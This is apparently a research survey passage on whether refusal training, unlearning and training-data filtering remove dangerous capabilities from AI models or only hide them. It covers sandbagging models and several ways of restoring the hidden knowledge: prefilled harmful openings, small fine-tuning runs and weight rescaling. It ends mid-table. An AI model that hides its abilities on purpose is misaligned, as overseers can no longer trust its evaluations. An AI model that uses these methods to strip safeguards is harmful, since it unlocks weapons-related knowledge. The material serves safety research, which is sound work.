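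Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the tested task restored the hidden performance of both sandbagging models. For one of them, the team ran out of time to try this on the relevant task, and the result came only afterwards. That model gained about 35 percentage points on a task where the password raised its score by only 13. Some ordinary models improved too, one of them by 10 points on a science test. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test itself, which would tend to inflate the figures. The method therefore raises performance well, but the size of the increase is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

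Noughts and crosses was the clearest case in which models seemed to have a latent general skill but did not. Many models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration because their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves they had just seen.

Hofstätter and colleagues found that steering a model's internal activity failed to bring out hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) later reported that a more targeted form of steering matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions across eleven password-locked models. The earlier failure was due to the particular steering method, at least for that type of question. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes harder test cases, including models trained directly against the elicitation methods.

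### Can a claim of latent capability be wrong?

Sceptics can fairly object that claims of "latent capability" have little value because no result could disprove them. A developer with enough data and computing power can teach a model almost any skill, so success doesn't show that the ability was already there, and after any failure a believer can reply that a better method exists.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the claim testable by limiting the length of the program used to adapt the model. They call a model "(b, δ)-adaptable" to a task if some program no longer than b bits gets it to score at least δ. The claim is trivial if b is unlimited but strong if b is only a few kilobytes, and one working program proves it. Nobody can completely disprove it, because the length of the shortest such program can't be computed, and any program researchers find gives only an upper limit on that length.

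A narrower claim, however, can be shown to be false. "Fine-tuning this model on 500 expert demonstrations will bring it to 80%" is false if a competent team tries it and gets 12%. The team should then publish the method, the number of examples, the computing power and the score, so that others know what it ruled out. Park and colleagues, for example, found that none of their methods produced small blue circles before about 6,000 updates. Developers who fine-tune their own models for harmful tasks before releasing the weights can report their failures in the same way.

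Two controls would make such reports more convincing. The first is to run the same method on a similar model with a deliberately hidden ability, which shows whether the method can find one. The second is to run it on a similar model that lacks the skill, as the ratio R requires, which shows whether the training is teaching the skill from scratch. Even then, two people can accept the same measurements and disagree about whether to call the capability latent, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to choose a single cutoff for b and δ. They see no principled way to set one.

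## Do refusal training and unlearning remove a capability or only hide it?

Refusal training and unlearning both change a model's weights, but tests so far suggest that they mostly hide capabilities. Unlearning hides them more thoroughly and may have removed them in a few experiments, but a little further training usually restores most of the lost performance.

### How refusal training works

Refusal training scores only what a model writes, whether the model learns by imitating sample replies or through rewards for its own. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses to will score as well as one that couldn't.

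A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the request and on the tokens so far:

P(reply) = P(t₁ | request) × P(t₂ | request, t₁) × P(t₃ | request, t₁, t₂) × …

Training can therefore make a harmful answer unlikely just by making its opening unlikely. If the probability of the first token falls from 0.9 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 900 times less likely, even if the probability of each later token, given the tokens before it, stays the same.

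Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training had mostly changed the first few tokens of replies in the models they studied. They compared the chat versions of two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with the base versions, which had no refusal training. On harmful requests, the predictions of the two versions differed most over those first tokens. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 such requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with a polite refusal, presumably because its training data contained many refusals that continued as refusals.

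Supplying the opening of a harmful answer had the opposite effect, raising the chat models' rate of harmful replies from near zero to over 50%. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training updates. Six updates could hardly have taught the model the content of answers across 11 categories of harm, so most of that content must already have been in the weights.

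Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data and rewards. People rarely write examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, training has little chance to penalise what it would write after a harmful opening.

More recent work shows that refusals can go deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged training method on three models and found that it suppressed unsafe text over the whole reply about three times as strongly as a standard method, and that the improvement persisted well past the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful replies more clearly as they get longer, although the signal is clear only at certain tokens. Shallow refusal is therefore a weakness of common training methods that developers can reduce. But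 a deeper refusal still works by making harmful text less likely, and the knowledge behind that text can remain in the model.

### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning deletes abilities, using small models whose abilities they already knew. In one experiment, they trained a model to count letters in a string, mainly the letter *a*, then fine-tuned it to count *b* using strings in which *b* always appeared one more time than *a*.

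The model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one, and it seems to have done roughly that. The researchers could still read the count of a from its internal activity. When they disabled 5 to 15 neurons, the model regained some of its ability to count a and got worse at the new task. They call a small change on top of an existing ability a "wrapper". Larger training steps altered the model more.

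They also tested models that write simple children's stories. After the models had learned to write plot twists, the researchers fine-tuned them to avoid twists, then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they gave the same final training to a model that had never seen stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the control and for the two fine-tuned versions that started at the same level.

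| Model | Before the final training | After 30 updates | After 300 updates | After 3,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught to avoid twists, version A | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Taught to avoid twists, version B | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Version B reached 81% after 300 updates and the control after 3,000, which gives an R of about 0.1. Version A also improved faster than the control at first but finished slightly below it. The percentages are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on only about 16 stories, so small differences mean little. The models' prediction error is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 updates to a level that the controls never reached.

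These were very small models, but the results of Qi and colleagues are consistent with a similar pattern in much larger ones.

### Later training can hide refusals too

If fine-tuning adds a thin layer, then further fine-tuning could hide refusal behaviour too. Companies often train a general model further in a specialised skill, which tends to make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, asked whether the refusals had been removed or were still latent. They studied two small reasoning models, which had learned to work through problems at length before answering.

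In one test, the models responded harmfully to 33% and 45% of requests. Adding safety reminders or examples to the prompt reduced the rates to between 17% and 34%, while accuracy on school mathematics fell by 5 to 13 percentage points. The drop in harmful responses alone is weak evidence of a hidden safety mechanism, because a model that follows instructions might obey a safety reminder even without one.

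The researchers then disabled neurons that were important for reasoning but not for a set of safety examples. Harmful responses fell markedly, but disabling a random 20% of neurons did not have this effect. This supports their view that reasoning training had masked the refusals, although a model that reasons badly may also be worse at giving harmful answers. They also trained a small set of added weights to make the model's internal activity on harmful requests more like that of the version with disabled neurons. They report that this made four reasoning models safer without reducing their ability to reason.

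Developers can therefore sometimes recover lost safety behaviour with little effort. But latent refusal behaviour does not prevent harm until someone reactivates it, and a person who wants harmful answers has no reason to do so.

### Unlearning with RMU

Unlearning is meant to change what the model knows. A widely studied method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. RMU fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces useless activations while ordinary text produces the same activations as before.

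It needs two collections of text, one hazardous and one ordinary. Training minimises a loss, or error score, with two parts, which *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the ordinary text

Here h(x) is the activations at a chosen layer of the model being trained, and h₀(x) is those of a frozen copy of the original. The vector u is a fixed random direction of length 1, and c sets how far to push along it. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, and α sets the weight given to preserving ordinary behaviour.

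Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, with u = (0.6, −0.8) and c = 5. The target for all hazardous text is c·u = (3, −4). If a passage on making a virus more transmissible produces (1, 2), its forget loss is (1 − 3)² + (2 + 4)² = 40, and training changes the weights to reduce it. A cake recipe that produces (2, 1) starts with a retain loss of zero. If its activations drift to (2, 2), the retain loss rises to 1, and training pushes them back toward (2, 1).

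Later layers then receive little usable information when the subject is hazardous. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so it writes wrong answers or nonsense. However, the loss doesn't require the stored facts to disappear, only that they no longer influence the activations at the chosen layer.

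*unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that removing the junk direction from the model's activity restored most of its coherence and much, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. RMU therefore seems to work partly by adding noise and partly by some deeper change. The noise can also affect users who mean no harm. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single word from the hazardous text could make a model misbehave on an otherwise ordinary question.

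### The WMDP benchmark

The usual test for RMU is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of the dangerous knowledge, because Li, Pan and colleagues did not want to publish a guide to weapons. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

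Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. A successful method should push a model's score towards 25% while leaving its general scores unchanged. A low score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge to help make a weapon. A model with a high score might still be unable to help, because making a weapon also requires combining many steps correctly.

Another version of the paper gives results for CUT, a method similar to RMU that pushes activations towards those of a "novice" instead of in a random direction. On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, CUT reduced the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. The researchers didn't try to unlearn chemistry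 because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general abilities.

They also looked for hidden knowledge. Simple classifiers that read the unlearned model's activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack was tried on one question from each subject and failed after more than seven hours, although it had quickly succeeded on the original model. The Center for AI Safety's web page about the project, *The WMDP Benchmark*, accordingly described unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge from the model "altogether".

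### Relearning tests

If a fact stays in the weights without affecting the activations, a classifier that reads activations cannot detect it. Retraining can bring such a fact back, but training on the forgotten facts might teach them again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that avoids this problem.

One test of whether unlearning removes knowledge uses facts that cannot be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. Researchers apply unlearning to all of the facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the rest. If the model recovers the remaining fifth, the retraining cannot have taught it those facts, so they must have stayed in the weights.

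Their strict definition of removal uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the correct answer to a question. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, it should be impossible to tell from U(θ) whether the training data gave the year as 1948 or 1949.

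The main experiments applied three methods, including RMU, to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Retraining used 628 questions and testing used 157. The results are given as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pre-training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% when it preserved general performance. Most of the knowledge had therefore survived, although the recovery rate slightly overstates how much, because even a model that had lost all of it would get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from each score leaves 45 of the original 55 points, or 82%.

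In one test, the researchers increased the strength of RMU, an unlearning method, until the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back much of the "forgotten" knowledge.

The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Two methods had recovery rates below 35%, near what guessing would produce, so they may really have removed the information. RMU's recovery rate stayed high. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially. If so, tests using such facts make unlearning look better than it is.

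This test can show that knowledge remains, but it can't prove that the knowledge is gone, because training could have hidden each fact in a different way. The test also works only for separate facts, since a skill like programming is hard to divide into parts that can't be inferred from one another.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different tests. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tried 11 ways of recovering hazardous biological knowledge. Five changed only the input, and six changed the model. Every unlearning method tested was vulnerable to at least some of them, and fine-tuning was especially effective. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that unlearning methods tended either to leave knowledge recoverable or to damage the model too broadly.

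*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can consistently undo the best refusal training and unlearning within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Independent testers have needed at most several hundred steps to undo even methods built to resist fine-tuning.

### Erasing concepts from image models

Concept erasure is the equivalent for image generators. A developer might fine-tune a generator so that requests for a particular person, or for nudity, produce something else. As with refusal training, this can stop those requests from producing the image without removing the generator's ability to make it.

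In the UNO relearning tests described earlier, erasure left traces of celebrity faces but largely withstood relearning on handwritten digits, so success on simple images may be weak evidence of success on faces.

Erasing every face a generator has learned would not help in the photo-app example, because the user uploads the colleague's face and the rest of the edit uses ordinary skills that the app needs. Developers can more easily erase a distinctive painting style or a single character, since few other requests depend on it.

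### When hiding is enough

Defenders of unlearning can reply that hidden knowledge adds no danger if users cannot reach it. Deeb and Roger partly agree, writing that safety may only require making information hard enough to access. The WMDP project likewise designed its method mainly for providers that keep their weights private.

This argument works best for apps and ordinary APIs. Their users can change their requests but not the weights, so they cannot retrain the model, and the 88% recovery rate from retraining does not apply to them. But an unusual request may still elicit the knowledge. Deeb and Roger cite a study in which people extracted harmful information from an RMU model with hand-written prompts, although the model had resisted many automated attacks.

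Users of a fine-tuning service supply their own training examples, so they can try to restore a hidden capability as a relearning test does. Hiding a capability is enough only if the provider rejects harmful examples or repairs the model before the user can run it. The WMDP paper proposes that the provider apply unlearning again after the user's fine-tuning. Hiding protects least when the weights can be downloaded, because anyone can retrain them without the provider knowing. A stolen copy of a hosted model would be equally exposed.

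Even complete removal would not stop a model from using text that someone gives it. Casper and colleagues describe a model with no knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper that contained the answer. Connecting an unlearned model to web search may therefore restore its access to some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove. The model might use those facts less well than a model with expertise in the subject would, but this is mostly untested in large models.

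### Distilling a fresh model

A more thorough approach is to unlearn first and then distill the result, which means training a new model to imitate it. The new model starts with random weights and learns only from the unlearned model's outputs. Facts that remain in the old weights but never affect those outputs should not carry over. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lee and others that uses distillation to make unlearned material harder to relearn.

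The method is expensive because the developer has to train another model well enough to reproduce everything worth keeping. Too little training leaves the new model less capable, and any hazardous knowledge that still shows in the old model's outputs can pass to the new one. A developer could instead leave hazardous material out of the original training data, but would have to start again if it had already trained a large model.

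Shang and colleagues use a less compute-intensive form of distillation to strengthen refusals in an existing model. Their teacher is a small model that learned safe behaviour in pre-training. The student writes replies, and training moves its prediction for each token closer to the teacher's. Afterwards, fine-tuning on school mathematics increased the student's rate of harmful replies by 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 for a similar model with ordinary refusal training. The student also remained more capable than its teacher, scoring 48.20% on general tests against the teacher's 27.42%. They report that the same approach makes unlearning more robust too. But because this student began as an ordinary pre-trained model, it may still hold hazardous knowledge from that training, whereas a student that started from random weights would have to learn it from the teacher.

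## Can a capability be kept out by choosing the training data?

Data filtering means leaving chosen material out of a model's training data. It avoids the main difficulty of unlearning, which is that the model has already learned the material. Experiments so far suggest that filtering can keep much specialised scientific knowledge out of a model, and that teaching the model this knowledge later takes more training than undoing unlearning does. But that training still takes little compute, and filtering is poorly suited to blocking abilities that draw on ordinary material.

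### The steps of a filter

The developer first defines the unwanted domain, for example by collecting papers that experts consider hazardous. Software then scores every document in the training collection for how closely it matches that domain, and the developer removes those that score above a threshold. The developer then trains a model from scratch on what is left, which is the expensive step. The developer tests this model for both the unwanted ability and ordinary abilities, ideally alongside a second model of the same design trained on the full collection. Without that second model, it is hard to tell whether a low score is due to the filter or to a weak model.

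Choosing a threshold means trading off recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, against precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and a filter removes 20,000, including 950 of the hazardous ones. Its recall is 95%, but its precision is under 5%. The model may still learn some of the subject from the 50 hazardous documents the filter missed, and the 19,050 harmless ones it removed may have contained useful biology.

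### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers set in training). The domain they wanted to keep out was the biology covered by the WMDP benchmark.

Their filter had two stages. A language model drew up a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics. Any document that contained at least two of the terms went to a classifier, which decided whether to remove it. More than 91% of the main collection skipped the classifier, which reduced the computation needed. Even when the researchers applied both stages to all the data, filtering used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

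A stronger version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the main collection. In tests, the list flagged about 98% of the hazardous papers, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Hazardous papers made up about a third of the test documents, far more than on the web, so the share of flagged web pages that were hazardous was probably much lower.

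A model can score 46% on the benchmark's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored about 43% and the strongly filtered one about 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder version that presented each possible answer separately, the scores were 36% and 24%. The average over four general tests fell by half a percentage point with the strong filter and rose by nearly two points with a weaker one.

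These models were weak even without filtering. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full benchmark, so the filter has not yet been tested on a model that would otherwise have expert-level knowledge.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on related biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. The researchers also fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not change. Fine-tuning on unrelated text can uncover hidden knowledge without supplying any that is missing, so the unchanged scores are good evidence that the filtered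 models had never learned much of the material.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues put the computing cost of one such run at about $50. That assumes the person already has suitable text to train on, and O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the main obstacle. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much of that expert effort an attacker would need to repeat.

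Like unlearning, filtering does not stop a model from using text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract at the same time.

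How much this matters depends on what the user could do alone. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool probably adds little when its user could run the same search. That seems right for a single fact in a readable abstract, but less so if a capable model can combine dozens of papers that its user could not follow. The limitation could be useful on a hosted model, because a provider could connect a filtered model to a specialist database for vetted users only.

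The researchers also mixed false biology into the training data, to make the models misinformed rather than just ignorant. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test questions.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document can be harmless overall and still teach a model something unwanted. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents, but the model picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep such passages or discard the rest of the document with them.

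Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a finer filter that acts on individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the unwanted domain and biology as the nearest subject worth keeping. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the model could read these tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, a blank marker replaced them.

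They expressed the effect as a slowdown in training:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

The slowdown grew with model size under both methods. For the largest models, it was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. A 7,000-fold slowdown means the filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Prediction error can make a method that acts directly on prediction look more effective than it is, so the researchers also tested the models on exam questions. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exams. Token filtering reduced biology scores slightly and left other subjects unaffected.

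Resistance to fine-tuning varied much more. To match the unfiltered model, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as one unlearned with RMU. A model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage over unlearning than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies differ in subject, model size and measure of recovery, so neither figure shows how filtering compares with unlearning in general.

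The ratio R requires a comparable model that lacks the skill, and a well-filtered model is the closest thing to one. With the token-removal model as the comparison, R for the RMU model is 1 ÷ 13, or about 0.08, so its medical knowledge was latent. With the document-filtered model as the comparison, R is about 0.67. The RMU model is the same in both cases, so the higher value probably reflects how much medicine the document filter let through.

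A model trained on filtered data might know too little about a subject to recognise questions it should decline. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that token filtering makes the task easy because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. However, their filtered models were worse at telling one medical field from another, so they could not easily learn to refuse questions about only one field.

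### Viral proteins

Protein language models learn by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in protein sequences. Developers usually release these models with open weights. For two of them, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, developers already left data on many viruses out of the training set because the models might otherwise help someone design a dangerous virus.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In models with 35 million parameters or more, filtering worsened predictions of viral sequences but barely affected predictions for other proteins. The gap widened with size. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. For other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

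The filter's effect was uneven across virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences in the 3-billion-parameter model. Predictions of mutation effects barely changed for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so the filter had more to prevent there. A developer worried about influenza could see a good average score and still have gained very little protection.

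Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, which is encouraging, but it is still trivial compared with that of laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues hope that a shortage of training data will offer some protection, but it offers less here because public databases contain many viral sequences.

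### Suppression during training

Filtering alone leaves the removed documents unused. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of them to push the model away from the unwanted subject while it was still learning everything else. They again chose medicine and removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most medical of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting that text.

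They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
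| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, DETER needed over 20 times as much text as document filtering alone. Its error on general text stayed close to the unfiltered model's, but it did somewhat worse on biology questions. The trend with size is promising but less clear than it looks in the table, because Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression and heavier token filtering for the largest models.

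A low score after this kind of training does not by itself prove that the model lacks medical knowledge, since the method deliberately makes the model wrong about medicine. How quickly the model relearns is better evidence. After RMU, the error on medical text fell steeply at the start of fine-tuning, which suggests the knowledge was still present, while after DETER it fell gradually.

Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning to 0.08%, the DETER and token-filtered models reached the same level on medical questions. Suppression therefore delayed recovery considerably but did not stop it.

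### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Another approach lets the model learn the unwanted material but confines it to a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes before release. In gradient routing, a method from Cloud and others, training on flagged text changes only the parameters set aside for it. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run can then produce both a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else, whereas filtering would require two full runs.

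Gradient routing may also cope better with imperfect labels. If a document filter misses a hazardous page, the whole network can learn from it. Under gradient routing, the part of the network set aside for that subject may already handle it well enough to absorb much of what the model would learn from an unflagged page, though Rathi and Radford say only that this should happen in principle. Later work by Roland and others covers language models of up to 5 billion parameters, and, according to Maiwald and colleagues, the method's effect on the unwanted subject also grows with model size. The developer must keep the complete version secure, because a leak would expose everything the deletion was meant to withhold.

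### Does the resistance come from missing knowledge?

All these studies measure resistance by how long fine-tuning takes. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) object in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this time depends on both the information a model contains and how its parameters represent what it does.

If a model's output depends on the product of two weights, it behaves the same whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 20 and 0.3, because both products are 6. But training moves each weight in proportion to the other, so a small step changes the product in proportion to the sum of the weights' squares. That sum is 13 for the first pair and about 400 for the second, so the model with the second pair learns about 31 times faster. Large language models contain many such products, and anyone who has the weights can rescale them with little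 computation and no new data, without changing any of the model's answers.

Rosati and colleagues applied this to two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. They fine-tuned each on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates, repeated this three times with the questions in a different order, and tested the resulting models on 100 other questions.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
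|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model removed its disadvantage on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it look as resistant as the filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once this effect is taken into account.

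The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. Accuracy on new questions matters more than accuracy on training questions, which a model can memorise. On new questions, the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models narrowed from 14.7 points to 6.0. With only 100 test questions, the remaining gap could be real or due to chance. The researchers also did not report results for a faster-learning version of the unfiltered model, which an attacker could make just as easily and which might have widened the gap again. The experiment also used only 293 updates, compared with 10,000 steps in the original study.

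Still, the result is concerning for anyone relying on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that the unfiltered model scored about 53% on the full set of questions before any fine-tuning. The rescaled filtered model roughly matched that score after training on fewer than 1,200 questions. Some of this gain may come from learning to exploit shortcuts, since about a third of the questions can be answered without reading them.

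The other studies partly address this. Rathi and Radford gave each model the learning rate (the size of the training steps) that restored its performance fastest, as did Glarou and Jaggi, so their comparisons do not simply penalise a model that learns slowly at one fixed rate. But tuning the learning rate may not be enough. In a separate test on a small unlearned model, Rosati and colleagues chose the best of three rates before and after rescaling, and recovery time still fell from 280 steps to 25. That was a single run, and the largest rate worked best both times, so a wider search might have reduced the difference.

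Their mathematical argument is stronger than their experiments. It includes a model with a single weight, which multiplies an input of −1 or +1 and should return the input unchanged. With the weight at 0, the output is always 0, so the model has no knowledge of the task. One training step can set the weight to 1, which makes every answer correct. A filtered model can therefore have an R near 1 even though anyone could easily train the missing skill into it.

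Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still be useful, but they rule out a guarantee based only on the absence of information. A developer who claims a filtered model resists tampering should therefore report the fastest recovery of the capability that testers could achieve, including after weight changes that leave the model's answers the same.

### Where filtering suits badly

Filtering has worked best on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It is much less effective against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering harmful text out of the training data did not consistently make models more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that such behaviour doesn't depend on particular facts, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent it.

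Filtering training data has had mixed results even within science. Casper and colleagues cite one test in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and another in which it failed for a narrow scientific topic. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they removed it, so it is hard to tell whether such failures come from filtering itself or from how it was implemented.

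Skills shared with legitimate work, such as finding flaws in software, are even harder to filter out. A filter could remove tutorials on breaking into computers, but a useful programming model still needs ordinary code and bug reports. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive cybersecurity as an unsolved case. They also leave open whether dangerous abilities can arise in practice from data that a filter has correctly approved.

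Choosing the training data probably won't keep every capability out of an image generator, because generators can combine concepts they learned separately. In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator, after removing sexually explicit pictures from the training data. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, so the company loosened it for version 2.1 the following month. A generator trained without pictures of naked bodies should be worse at drawing them. But such a filter would do little to prevent the bikini edit from the photo-app example, which only requires combining a face with swimwear.

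## How do apps, APIs and fine-tuning services differ in what they expose?

Developers can rarely filter a harmful ability out of the training data when it draws on ordinary skills, but they can still control how people access the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of a developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the text in, ask customers what they want the model for, and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients.

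Vetting of this kind works best with a hosted model, which runs on its provider's or a cloud partner's computers. People can reach a hosted model through the provider's own app, an API, another company's product built on that API, or a fine-tuning service. None of these gives users the weights, but they differ in what users can change and in what the provider can see and stop.

### Structured access

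Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for giving people controlled use of a model without what they would need to alter or rebuild it. A provider that hosts a model can let people use it without giving them a copy of the model file.

Limiting how people use a model takes two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. They include refusal training, filters, identity checks, limits on the number of requests, and rules that the provider enforces by monitoring. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by retraining the model or building their own copy. Keeping the weights private is the simplest of these.

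Publishing only part of a model gives its developer less control than hosting it. Microsoft researchers who worried that their chatbot DialoGPT might produce offensive text released it without the code needed to generate text. As Shevlane points out, the model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online had full use of it. The researchers also could not take the files back, whereas a provider that hosts its model can tighten the rules later or cut off one user.

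One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies a great deal of power over who may use the technology. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He adds, rightly, that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. But until an outside body sets the rules, a company that profits from selling access decides who gets it.

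### The four routes compared

OpenAI documents its hosted routes in enough detail to compare them. The table follows its rules, and other providers' rules may differ.

| Route | What the user controls | What the provider can see | Do the app's filters apply? | Whom the provider can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Requests and uploaded files | Each account's requests and results | Yes | One user |
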